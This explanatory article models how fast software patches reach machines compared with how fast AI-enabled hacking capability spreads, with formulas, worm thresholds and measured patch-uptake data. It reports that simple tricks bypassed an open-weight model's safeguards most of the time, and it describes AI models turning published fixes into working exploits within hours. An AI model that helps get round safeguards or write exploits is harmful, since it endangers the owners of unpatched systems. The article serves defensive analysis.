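# Timing models of defensive deployment and the spread of AI offensive capability

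## What two speeds are being compared?

Timing models of defensive deployment are simple models that compare how fast a defence reaches the systems that need it with how fast the ability to attack those systems reaches people who would use it. They are used mainly in cybersecurity, where people can measure both speeds. A working fix protects nobody until someone installs it, and a hacking capability threatens few people while only one laboratory has it. So a defence can work as intended and still fail because too few systems have it by the time many attackers have the capability it is meant to stop.

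In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model able to build sophisticated attack code from start to finish on its own. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Under a programme named Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix their flaws first. In August the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify, and that nobody can recall. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it too could build such attack code on its own. Although they work for Anthropic, a competitor, they give specific figures for the model's safeguards, which simple tricks got past between 64% and 100% of the time in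 simulated tests. Outsiders therefore had a model with abilities of the same kind within about four months of Anthropic's announcement.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a software library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. The library checks certificates, the digital documents that prove a website belongs to, say, a particular bank. It mistakenly accepted certain forged certificates as genuine. Such a mistake is a **vulnerability**, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow. Mythos Preview also built an **exploit** for it, which is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker with this exploit could have run a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors.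 The library's maintainers have since released a **patch**, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

Until that release the flaw was a **zero-day**, a vulnerability with no available patch. A vulnerability that is publicly known and patched, but not yet fixed everywhere, is an **n-day**, where n is the number of days since disclosure. If a router's manufacturer has not yet built the new version of the library into its own updates, the router is as vulnerable as it was before, and its owner may not know that it contains wolfSSL. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to n-days. They consider n-days in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch shows an attacker where to look.

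### The defender's steps

Between a flaw that nobody knows of and a machine that is safe from it lie six pieces of work, usually in this order:

1. Find the flaw.
2. Confirm it, which means reproducing it and judging how serious it is.
3. Write a fix that removes the flaw without breaking anything else.
4. Publish the fix, often with a public notice describing the flaw.
5. Install it on every affected machine.
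6. Check that the installation took effect, and that no attacker got in beforehand.

A researcher may find a flaw, a volunteer on another continent may write the fix, and thousands of system administrators who know neither person must install it.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse, much of it maintained by volunteers). By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that came directly from Anthropic without outside review, and had patched 629 of the flaws. These figures make it fairly clear that work piles up after discovery, and Anthropic names human review as the step that limits the rate. The count doesn't cover whether patches are installed,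 so those that maintainers have released may not have reached many machines.

The number of patches will rise, because many reports are recent and maintainers by convention have 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) found only 202 patched flaws in Anthropic's itemised ledger, compared with its headline count of 421 in September. He also found that Anthropic's model had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. There are therefore probably fewer dangerous flaws than the headline numbers suggest. But Garrity and Anthropic agree that machines find flaws in bulk and that people are slow to confirm and fix them.

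AI speeds up finding flaws most readily, while the record on writing fixes is mixed. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Serious flaws in open-source software took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Yet businesses using a weaker, publicly available model on their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic's explanation is that businesses can fix their own code without going through a volunteer and a disclosure process. If that is right, a good part of the delay in open-source software comes from the handover between organisations, which a model that writes better code will not remove.

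Installing patches is even harder to speed up. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, point out that developers must test a patch for conflicts with other software, and that administrators must then test it again while keeping their services running. An untested update can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. In November 2026, outages struck Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase, among others, within about a week. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, cite press reports that the rush to patch may be breaking things. An administrator may therefore have good reason to wait a few days before installing a patch, even though the machine remains exposed in the meantime.

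### The attacker's steps

On the offensive side, a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at the time) first gains the capability. Other people then reproduce or obtain it, learn to use it, and begin attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar chain for AI harms in general, running from development through diffusion and use to an initial harm and its wider impact. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a new model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff (the use), gets into the company's files (the initial harm) and sells a weapon design to a foreign state (the impact). Separating these stages is useful because a defender can break the chain at several of them. Restricting who has the model limits diffusion, while a patch acts later by making an attempted attack fail.

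An attacker can complete the second step, getting hold of the capability, in any of several ways. A rival company may train a comparable model and then release its parameters or have them stolen. A user can also write prompts that get past a model's restrictions. Bernardi and colleagues note that the parameters of Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after Meta offered them to researchers on request.

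AI shortens exploit writing far more than the rest of an attack. A real campaign also requires someone to pick targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and Xiao and colleagues stress that all of this still takes time and money. Writing the exploit historically depended most on scarce experts, but current models do it well, probably in part because a computer can check the result. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on the Firefox browser, an exploit succeeded if it read a secret from a file that should have been out of its reach and failed to do so on the patched version. A model can retry against such a test without human help. There is no equally simple test of whether a patch will leave a hospital's systems running.

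### Two clocks for the offence

The speed of offence can mean two different things, which people often confuse. The capability clock measures how long a general hacking ability takes to spread from the frontier to everybody else, which is a matter of months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the current lag in its title. The exploit clock measures how long an attacker needs to turn one published fix into a working attack, which now takes hours or days.

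The exploit clock starts when the fix becomes public. The attacker compares the old code with the new, works out which mistake the change corrects, and writes an exploit for machines that still have the mistake. This used to take specialists weeks. When Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a set of past Firefox fixes, the model wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had published that fix as source code 18 days before it shipped the repaired browser. The interval between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines is called the **patch gap**.

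The clocks also differ in how often they run. The capability clock runs once for each level of ability. The exploit clock restarts whenever a patch is published, which is a necessary step in the defence, and installing one patch in time gives a defender no head start on the next. Early access to a strong model can give defenders several months to look for flaws without giving their users that long to install each resulting patch.

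Still, the clocks are connected, because the number of people with a fast exploit clock depends on the capability clock. In the spring of 2026, an hour-long exploit clock was a concern mainly because of the few organisations with access to Mythos Preview and anyone who might steal it. By October the concern was wider, because Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, had repeated the exercise with the freely downloadable GLM-5.3 for about $1,000 in computing. The spread of capability also brings a danger to which the exploit clock does not apply, because attackers whose models can find new flaws need not wait for a patch.

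### The adaptation buffer

Defenders can use the months on the capability clock to prepare. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), named this time the **adaptation buffer**, which she describes as a limited window in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can put defences in place first. In her diagram, the buffer begins with a clear forecast of the capability and ends when the capability is widely available. The forecast may come before any model has the capability, which would make the buffer longer than the lag between frontier and open-weight models. Ee and Kraprayoon, who take up the term, start the buffer later, when someone first demonstrates the capability, so they and Toner could give it different lengths while agreeing on the facts.

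Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals by tracking advanced chips, guarding model parameters and building safeguards into models. She accepts that the danger is real and doesn't oppose the measures themselves, but she objects to relying on them indefinitely. Her objection is based on a distinction between two kinds of target.

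A frontier target is whatever the best model can do at a given moment. Reaching it keeps getting more expensive, so few organisations stay in contention and a government can hope to watch them. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. It may be very expensive to reach the first time, but the cost then falls quickly. Toner remarks that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later, and research listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has since put the interval at a year or less. Misuse depends on fixed capabilities, because a power grid does not become harder to hack when the frontier advances.

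Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. The available prices for AI training suggest a similar decline. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million for the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. These figures are for general language ability, and the price of a given level of hacking skill may not fall at the same rate, but Toner's argument only requires that it keep falling.

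Toner grants that defenders with the best model can hold off attackers with an older one to some extent in some cases, and she treats this as one use of the buffer among several. Judging by the defender's six steps, though, the frontier cannot be all that matters. A software company's better model does not help a water utility that has not installed the company's last update.

She describes two ways to lengthen a buffer. Limited and targeted restrictions can delay wide availability, and she includes the ordinary practice of keeping new frontier models private for a while. Better forecasting can help people see the capability coming earlier. Her example is the trials in which AI companies measure how much their models would help someone make a biological weapon. Ee and Kraprayoon note that restriction delays a model's benefits, makes the developer's claims about it hard to verify, and divides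 those who have access from those who do not. Forecasting avoids most of these problems, but it helps only if somebody acts on the forecast.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Operators of critical infrastructure may not manage to overhaul their practices in time, or someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer early even without a new release. Ee and Kraprayoon worry more that defenders will waste the time. They compare the risk to China's experience with Covid-19. Strict controls held the virus off for about two years, but many of the vulnerable elderly went unvaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended.

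## When does a working defence arrive too late?

Putting the defence and the attackers on one calendar shows whether an adaptation buffer is long enough. Day 0 is the day defenders learn what is coming, and day B, the end of the buffer, is the day attackers in general have the capability. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) instead starts the count on the day AI companies tell governments about a dangerous capability. The arithmetic works from any starting day, as long as it is the same for both sides.

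### A race against a fixed date

A defence takes L days to produce. For a patch, this includes every step up to publication, after which machines begin to install it. **Coverage** is the share of exposed systems on which the defence is active at a given time, and it is zero on day L.

The simplest assumption about uptake is that, in any given week, the same proportion of the machines still waiting will install the patch. The number without it then halves at regular intervals, as a radioactive substance decays. The length of that interval is the **patch half-life**, h. Some machines never get the patch, because nobody looks after them or because the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. The **coverage ceiling**, c_max, is the highest coverage the defence ever reaches. Together these give the coverage on any day t after day L:

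coverage(t) = c_max × (1 − 2^(−(t − L)/h))

One half-life after the patch comes out, coverage is half of the ceiling, and after two half-lives it is three quarters.

Let c* be the coverage that defenders need. Setting coverage equal to c* and solving for t gives the day on which they reach it, and the defence is in time if that day comes no later than B:

L + h × log₂(c_max / (c_max − c*)) ≤ B

The logarithm is the number of half-lives needed to reach the target. If the ceiling is 100%, reaching 95% means cutting the unpatched share to one twentieth, which takes 4.3 half-lives. Reaching 99% means cutting it to one hundredth, which takes 6.6.

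Suppose a patch takes 14 days to produce, its half-life is 30 days, every machine eventually installs it, and the buffer is 180 days. These numbers are invented, but the buffer is plausible. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports British government tests in which leading open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, though it warns that a lag between release dates is not the same as the time until somebody attacks. The table shows this case and some variations.

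| Days to produce (L) | Half-life (h) | Ceiling | Target | Day the target is reached | Result with B = 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 30 | 100% | 95% | 144 | 36 days to spare |
| 14 | 30 | 100% | 99% | 213 | 33 days late |
| 14 | 100 | 100% | 95% | 446 | 266 days late |
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 95% | 432 | 252 days late |
| 14 | 30 | 96% | 95% | 212 | 32 days late |
| 14 | 30 | 90% | 95% | never | fails |

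The first two rows have the same patch and the same attackers. The defence succeeds if defenders can tolerate 5% of machines being unpatched, and fails if they can tolerate only 1%.

### What a day is worth

Cutting L by a day gives the defenders one more day of slack, as does adding a day to B. Cutting the half-life by a day gives them 4.3 more days at a 95% target and 6.6 at 99%, because the saving recurs with every halving. In the fourth row of the table, where installation is slow, writing perfect patches instantly would bring the 95% date forward by two weeks, from day 446 to day 432. With a 14-day L, defenders can meet the 180-day deadline only if the half-life is at most 38 days for a 95% target or 25 days for 99%.

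These figures compare days and leave out costs. Shortening patch writing by a week may cost much less than shortening the half-life of hospital equipment by a day. But L cannot fall below zero, which limits the benefit of faster patch writing.

The ceiling on coverage can make all the other parameters irrelevant. If a tenth of machines will never install the patch, coverage cannot reach 95%, however long the buffer is. A ceiling slightly above the target also causes delay, because coverage grows more slowly as it nears the ceiling. With a ceiling of 96%, reaching 95% takes 212 days instead of 144. Low ceilings occur in practice. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) followed ten popular Windows programs on 8.4 million computers, and only Chrome reliably reached 90% coverage. Defenders who face a low ceiling have to replace the remaining machines, disconnect them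 or shield them from outside, because speeding up the existing updates will not help.

The same formula covers the exploit clock, on which an attacker turns a published fix into an attack. Here L is zero, because the patch is already out, and B may be a single day. With a half-life of 30 days, coverage after one day is 2.3%. Reaching 95% in that time would require a half-life of under six hours. If the fix is public as source code before users can install it, as happened with Firefox, coverage is zero throughout the patch gap, even if users are willing to update.

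### Attackers who arrive gradually

A single date B treats attackers as absent on day 179 and at full strength on day 180. In reality a few skilled groups come early and many others follow. The usual description of such a spread is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped: it climbs slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off when most of those who want the capability have it. If m is the day on which half of the eventual attackers have it, and k sets how steep the curve is, the share of attackers on day t is

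attackers(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

There is then no deadline to meet or miss. A better measure is harm, which on any day is roughly proportional to the number of attackers multiplied by the number of systems open to them:

total harm = the sum over all days of attackers(t) × (1 − coverage(t))

The unit is a full day of exposure, which is a day when all the eventual attackers face a population with no protection.

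If the attackers in the first row of the table instead build up from 10% of their eventual number on day 120 to 90% on day 240, with the midpoint still on day 180, total harm comes to about 1.9 full days of exposure. About three fifths of that falls before day 180, when the fixed-date version has no harm. With a half-life of 100 days the total is about 48, so making the half-life a little over three times as long multiplies the harm by about 26. If the half-life stays at 30 days but the ceiling is 90%, harm reaches about 20 full days in the first year and then grows by more than 36 every year, for as long as the unpatched machines stay in service and attackers stay interested.

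Gradual arrival also changes what extra time is worth. In the fixed-date model, an extra day of buffer is worth the same to everyone. In the gradual model, delaying all attackers by 30 days roughly halves the harm when the half-life is 30 days, but reduces it by only about a fifth when the half-life is 100 days. Holding back a capability therefore helps most the defenders who already patch quickly, and a country whose systems take a year to patch gains little from another month. A fuller model would also make the arrival date random, which matters for valuing early access but not for this comparison.

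*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) adds up the harm from one flaw in a similar way, from its creation until the patch is in place. In the main model, each attacker working on a flaw attracts others, so their number can grow exponentially without levelling off. The defender discovers flaws at one average rate and then patches them at another (patches wait in a queue, which matters when flaws arrive in bulk). The expected number of attacks is finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the discovery rate and the patching rate, so being fast at one task does not make up for being too slow at the other. For a fixed total effort, the best split makes the two rates equal, after reducing the patching rate to allow for newly arriving flaws.

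In one example, attackers grow at a net rate of 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and the patching rate is 0.20. The expected number of attacks per flaw is 34. AI then doubles the abilities of both sides, raising the attackers' net growth rate to 0.55, the discovery rate to 0.50 and the patching rate to 1.20. The expected number of attacks becomes infinite because the attackers' growth rate now exceeds the discovery rate.

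The example depends on the debatable choice to double the rate at which attackers attract others but not the rate at which they finish and leave. Attackers' net growth is the first rate minus the second, so it more than triples while discovery only doubles. If attackers also finished twice as fast, growth would be 0.30 and the defenders would still be ahead. The infinite average comes from rare flaws that stay open for a very long time while the crowd of attackers around them keeps growing, and it doesn't mean that every flaw is attacked endlessly. No real crowd of attackers grows forever, and when Cosandal and colleagues let attackers' interest fade, the growth eventually stops. Their result is therefore best read as a warning that equal improvement on both sides can still change the level of security, and that long-neglected flaws can account for most of the damage.

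### How much coverage is enough?

When criminals scan the internet for any victim they can find, each newly patched machine removes one victim, so no particular level of coverage is "enough" and the harm sum describes the situation well. A target such as 95% has a more precise meaning when the attack is a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help.

Let R be the number of machines that each infected machine would go on to infect if none were protected. If a share c of machines is protected, that share of the worm's attempts fails, and each infected machine infects only R × (1 − c) others. When that number is below 1, every generation of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. The coverage needed is therefore

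c* = 1 − 1/R

An R of 3 requires 67% coverage, an R of 10 requires 90%, and an R of 20 requires 95%. Epidemiologists use the same formula for vaccination. If the ceiling is 100%, putting this formula into the deadline shows that defenders reach the threshold on day L + h × log₂R, so each doubling of R delays them by one half-life.

Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, derive R as the rate at which an infected machine infects others divided by the rate at which infected machines recover, so R depends on the speed of clean-up as well as on the worm. In July 2001, the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours through a documented flaw in Microsoft's web server software, according to Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) in *Internet Quarantine*. At its early pace, each infected machine infected about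 1.8 others an hour. If every machine had been cleaned an hour after infection, R would have been 1.8 and 44% coverage would have stopped the worm. With a day's delay, R is about 43 and the coverage needed rises to 98%. Most owners took sixteen days to close the hole, and if machines stay infectious that long, the threshold is about 99.9%. *Internet Quarantine* argues more generally that most thresholds in the earlier literature do not apply to worms, because worms infect machines many orders of magnitude faster than earlier viruses did while people clean up no faster.

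Once a fast worm is loose, it is usually too late to begin patching. Shakkottai and Srikant (2006), in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, calculate that a worm like Code-Red leaves defenders about seven hours. In their model, a fixed set of servers handing out patches hardly slows the worm, and about 200,000 machines are infected by then. If each patched machine instead passes the patch on, the patch also spreads exponentially. When it spreads twice as fast as the worm, infections peak at around a thousand and are gone in about five hours. But this requires machines to accept new code within hours, before administrators have time to test it, and that testing is what keeps many half-lives long.

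Estimating R for a real worm in advance is difficult. Chernikova and colleagues released WannaCry, the ransomware worm of 2017, among 51 virtual machines cut off from the internet. They tested fifteen versions that differed in how aggressively they scanned. Dividing their average infection rate by their average recovery rate gives an R between about 0.35 and 1.6, depending on the version. Taken literally, even the highest estimate implies that patching fewer than two machines in five would stop WannaCry, which hit more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries. A small closed network offers a worm few targets, and only about a quarter of the machines in the experiment became infected. The estimates may describe an outbreak inside one office, but they can't be used to set a worldwide patching target.

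The formula also assumes that any machine can infect any other equally easily. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* points out that R may differ for every machine on a real network. Chernikova and colleagues show that the threshold then depends on the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of connections, which rises when a few members, the hubs, have very many links. In one map of 11,174 networks that make up part of the internet, the average member has about four links, but the eigenvalue is 60. An infection that seems too weak to spread based on the average number of links can therefore spread through the hubs. For the same reason, protecting the hubs first may achieve more than the coverage figure suggests.

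A patch may also fail to protect the machine that has it. Epidemiologists allow for vaccine failure by dividing the herd immunity threshold by the vaccine's efficacy, as in *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission*. If R is 20, the threshold is 95%, so a vaccine that works 95% of the time must be given to everybody. Patches can fail because, as Nappa and colleagues found, many computers hold several copies of the same vulnerable code, for instance a video component inside both a browser and a document reader. The owner updates one program, believes the flaw is gone, and remains open to attack through the other.

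Average coverage is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who wants to get into one particular organisation. If 99% of all machines have the patch and each is patched independently, a firm with a hundred machines has a 63% chance of owning at least one without it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Bringing that chance below 10% would require coverage of about 99.9%, which the illustrative example doesn't reach until day 311. In practice patching isn't independent, because one administrator usually looks after all of a firm's machines. Well-run firms are safer than this calculation suggests and neglected ones are less safe, and neither can work out its own risk from the average. If the attacker wants one specific machine, such as the controller of a dam, all that matters is whether that machine has the patch.

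### An early model of patching against exploitation

In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) used measured delays to ask which kind of automation would help attackers or defenders most. AI models could not yet turn a patch into a working exploit, so they treated that ability as hypothetical. Their model multiplies the share of machines without the patch by the share of flaws that have an exploit to get the share of systems that an attacker could exploit on each day after a flaw becomes public.

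Lohn and Jackson took their inputs from earlier studies. About 78% of flaws already had a patch on the day of disclosure, so they focused on the other 22%. On the curve they fitted, half of those get a patch within about ten days. Installation was much slower, with half of the patches adopted in about 100 days. Their equation represents this as about one in 144 of the remaining machines installing the patch each day. About half of flaws had an exploit within 50 days, and some never got one. With these delays, the exploitable share rises to a peak of 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year.

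Lohn and Jackson then sped up one stage at a time. Writing patches instantly made little difference, since patch writing was never the main delay. The effect of instant exploit writing was large, because every unpatched machine is then exploitable from the first day. Installing patches five times faster helped a great deal, even against instant exploits. In the policy version of the paper, they estimate that this would lower the peak by about 25% and reduce the number of exposed computers on day 100 "by 400 percent". A reduction of more than 100% is impossible, so they presumably mean that exposure would otherwise be four or five times as high. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a one-page summary from CSET, the Georgetown University centre where both worked, estimates that if AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without either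 technology. Speeding up both sides equally favours the attacker because the slowest step, installation, is the defender's.

Lohn and Jackson call their models highly uncertain and hope mainly that stating assumptions exactly will improve the debate. Some of the assumptions now look too favourable to defenders. Their installation curve has no ceiling, although they mention systems that can never be patched, so exposure after the first year is probably higher than they calculate. They count whether an exploit exists, not how many people have it. Their 50-day figure for exploits describes human specialists, but an AI model can now produce a working exploit in an hour. Their hypothetical case of instant exploits is therefore a better guide than their baseline, at least for software on which AI models do well. These points strengthen their main finding that faster installation helps more than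 faster patch writing.

Their 100-day half-life may be too pessimistic. They took it from Nappa and colleagues, whose summary gives a median of 45 days for half of the vulnerable machines to install a patch. Using 45 days moves the 95% target in the illustrative example from day 446 to day 208, so it misses the 180-day buffer by four weeks instead of almost nine months.

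## How fast do fixes reach the machines that need them?

The worked example used an invented half-life of 30 days and assumed every machine would eventually be patched. Measured half-lives range from under two weeks for office computers to more than a year for some server software. In the largest recent dataset, about one in eleven patch installations had still not been done after a year.

### How researchers measure uptake

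Nobody can observe every machine, so each estimate relies on partial data. In an internet-wide scan, researchers send a request to every public address and record which version of a program answers. A scan covers the whole world quickly but misses everything behind a firewall. It can also count a patched machine as unpatched if the vendor fixed an old version without changing its number. Telemetry, in which software on users' devices reports what is installed, includes machines that outsiders can't see. Nappa and colleagues used it for their study of Windows programs. Telemetry covers only people who run the reporting software, and they may be more careful than average.

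Many companies run vulnerability scanners, which check their machines repeatedly until a flaw is gone. These scans miss machines a company has forgotten it owns, as well as companies that don't pay for scanning. For software libraries, researchers can read public dependency records, which list the versions each program uses. The records show when a developer adopted a fix, but not whether anyone installed the updated program.

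Machines that disappear are a particular problem for internet-wide scans. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for servers running Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own hardware. Ollama has no built-in password check, so anyone who finds an exposed server can use it. The scans found 152,137 addresses over the year and about 13,000 on an average day.

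For one of the flaws, which let attackers bypass authentication, the share of servers with an older version fell from 61% to 41% in the two months after the fix came out. That drop would mean a half-life of about 105 days if it all came from patching, but Xu and colleagues found few upgrades when they followed individual addresses for five flaws. Only 0.43% to 2.9% of the addresses with an old version had upgraded by the end. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and new servers with newer versions further lowered the share with old ones. For one flaw with a fix from 2024, the share of servers with an older version rose from 7.9% to 9.3%, largely because a single old version remained in wide use.

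When an address vanishes, the owner may have switched the server off, put it behind a firewall or moved it. Some owners probably replaced an old server with an updated one at another address, a fix the study could not detect. The low upgrade figures therefore understate how many owners dealt with the problem. Even so, if the flaw with the most upgrades also lost the most addresses, only about 8% of the addresses still visible had upgraded. A fall in the share of vulnerable servers is therefore weak evidence of patching where servers come and go quickly.

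### Measured speeds

The security company Qualys has the largest recent set of scanner records, covering more than 10,000 organisations. Its report, *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, uses the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, maintained by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The dataset has 527.3 million instances (one flaw on one machine) for 2025 alone. The report also looks closely at 52 flaws for which the date of the first attack is known.

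Figures for edge devices, such as the firewalls and remote-access gateways between a company and the internet, come from Verizon's 2025 breach report, as quoted by the security professionals' association ASIS International. The security company Tenable supplied data on the 17 flaws involved. For libraries, *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (Yang-Smith and Abdellatif, 2025) used the records of Maven, the main public collection of Java packages.

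| System | Period | Sample | Median or half-life | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Windows programs, including browsers | five years, published 2015 | 8.4 million computers | 45 days | Nappa and colleagues |
| Office computers and their programs | 2022–2025 | part of the set of 52 flaws | under 14 days | Qualys |
| Edge devices | Nov 2023–Oct 2024 | 17 flaws | 32 days; 54% fully fixed within the year | ASIS International |
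| Servers and network equipment | 2022–2025 | eight of the 52 flaws | 49 to 530 days, depending on the flaw | Qualys |
| Java packages, fix available before the flaw was public | to Aug 2024 | 46,536 cases | 151 days | Yang-Smith and Abdellatif |
| Java packages, flaw public before the fix | to Aug 2024 | 3,313 cases | 249 days | Yang-Smith and Abdellatif |
| Exposed Ollama servers | Feb 2025–Feb 2026 | 152,137 addresses | not reached; at most 2.9% upgraded in place | Xu and colleagues |
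| All systems, flaws in CISA's catalogue | 2025 | 527.3 million instances | about 17 days after listing (interpolated) | Qualys |

The rows are not directly comparable. The figure for all systems is measured from the day CISA lists a flaw, which may be long after the patch came out, while the Maven figures are measured from the patch's release. Administrators also have the most reason to fix flaws in CISA's catalogue, so ordinary flaws probably stay open longer. Still, the gap between office computers and servers is too wide for differences in method to explain. Qualys attributes it to automatic patching on office computers, whereas servers need manual updates during scheduled downtime.

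Automatic updates probably explain much of Chrome's lead in Nappa and colleagues' study. Comparable figures for industrial controllers and medical devices are hard to find, partly because companies are reluctant to scan equipment that an unexpected probe can disrupt. The nearest substitute is the 2009 edition of Qualys's *Laws of Vulnerabilities*, in which manufacturing companies had the longest half-life, at 51 days, and service companies the shortest, at 21.

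The average half-life in that edition was about 30 days, the same as in the first edition of 2003. Eric Rescorla found a similar delay in *Security Holes... Who Cares?* (2003), for which he repeatedly probed servers that had a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Two weeks after the announcement, more than two thirds were still vulnerable, and a second wave of patching came only when a worm began to exploit the flaw. Administrators of popular websites reacted much faster to Heartbleed, another OpenSSL flaw, which made headlines around the world in April 2014. But *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), by Durumeric and colleagues, found that patching levelled off after about two weeks, and that some 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable almost two months after disclosure.

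Rescorla's second wave of patching complicates the timing models, which treat coverage and attacks as independent. If attacks prompt people to patch, coverage will rise faster once attacks begin than a half-life measured during a period without attacks would suggest, though this won't help the victims whose losses prompted others to patch.

### How dependencies add delays together

Most programs depend on libraries that other people wrote, and those libraries depend on further libraries. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (Ul Haq, Wang and Allison, 2025) examined about four million releases of Java packages. Only 1% had a known flaw in their own code, but 46.8% had one in the packages they depended on. Not all of these releases are exploitable, because a program may never run the faulty part of a library, but their developers still have to adopt a fix or establish that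 they don't need it.

As in Lohn and Jackson's data, writing the original fix is seldom the slow step. Yang-Smith and Abdellatif found that maintainers had patched 81.6% of the flaws in Maven before public disclosure. In the most common case, packages that depended directly on the repaired library then took a median of 151 days to adopt the available fix. This median leaves out the third of cases in which a package adopted the fix before disclosure, which makes adoption look slower than it was. It also seems to leave out packages that never adopted the fix, because the study groups every case by when adoption happened, and that omission would make adoption look faster.

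Delays add up because a fix usually moves through a chain of dependencies one link at a time. Suppose an online shop uses a payment package, which uses a web package, which uses the repaired library. The web package has to pick up the fix first, then the payment package, then the shop. If the delay at each link follows the same decay curve as patch installation, with a half-life of 151 days, the median wait is 366 days for two links and 583 days for three. These totals are longer than two or three times 151 because a single slow link delays the whole chain. Developers can sometimes shorten the wait by requesting the repaired library directly, but this may break the packages in between.

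Fixes for phones also pass through several organizations before they reach users. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues, 2019) covers 2,470 flaws that Google patched in Android between 2015 and 2019. Fixes for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, took an average of 325 days to get from the Linux developers into Google's security bulletins, and fixes from the chip maker Qualcomm took an average of 308 days. Phone manufacturers then had to adapt each fix to their own models before owners could install it. Google may have become faster since 2019.

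Linux developers don't fix every version at the same speed. They maintain several older versions for products that cannot move to the newest one. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) followed 6,464 flaws through six such versions. Newer versions received fixes sooner, while older ones kept unresolved flaws. A flaw's severity score had almost no relation to how quickly it was fixed, so a device built on an old version may wait a long time even for an important fix.

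### The long tail

The 2025 records in Qualys' report can directly test the deadline formula's assumption that the half-life is constant. About 14% of instances were already closed on the day CISA listed the flaw, and 68.1% were still open a week later. From there, the half-life calculated for each period grows more than tenfold.

| Days after listing | Still open at the end of the period | Half-life during the period |
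|---|---|---|
| 7 to 28 | 35.0% | 22 days |
| 28 to 91 | 20.6% | 82 days |
| 91 to 182 | 13.4% | 147 days |
| 182 to 364 | 9.0% | 317 days |

About 47 million instances were open after a year. An analyst with only the first month's data would have predicted a few thousand, with 99% coverage by about day 140.

Mixing fast and slow machines is enough to produce this pattern, even if each kind follows the exponential formula exactly. Suppose that 80% of machines have a half-life of 10 days and the other 20% have a half-life of 200 days. The share still unpatched on day t is then

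unpatched(t) = 0.8 × 2^(−t/10) + 0.2 × 2^(−t/200)

Half of all machines have the patch by day 14. The table compares a forecast based on that single 14-day half-life with what happens in the mixed population.

| Coverage | Forecast from the early half-life | Day on which the mixed population gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 14 |
| 90% | 46 | 200 |
| 95% | 59 | 400 |
| 99% | 91 | 864 |

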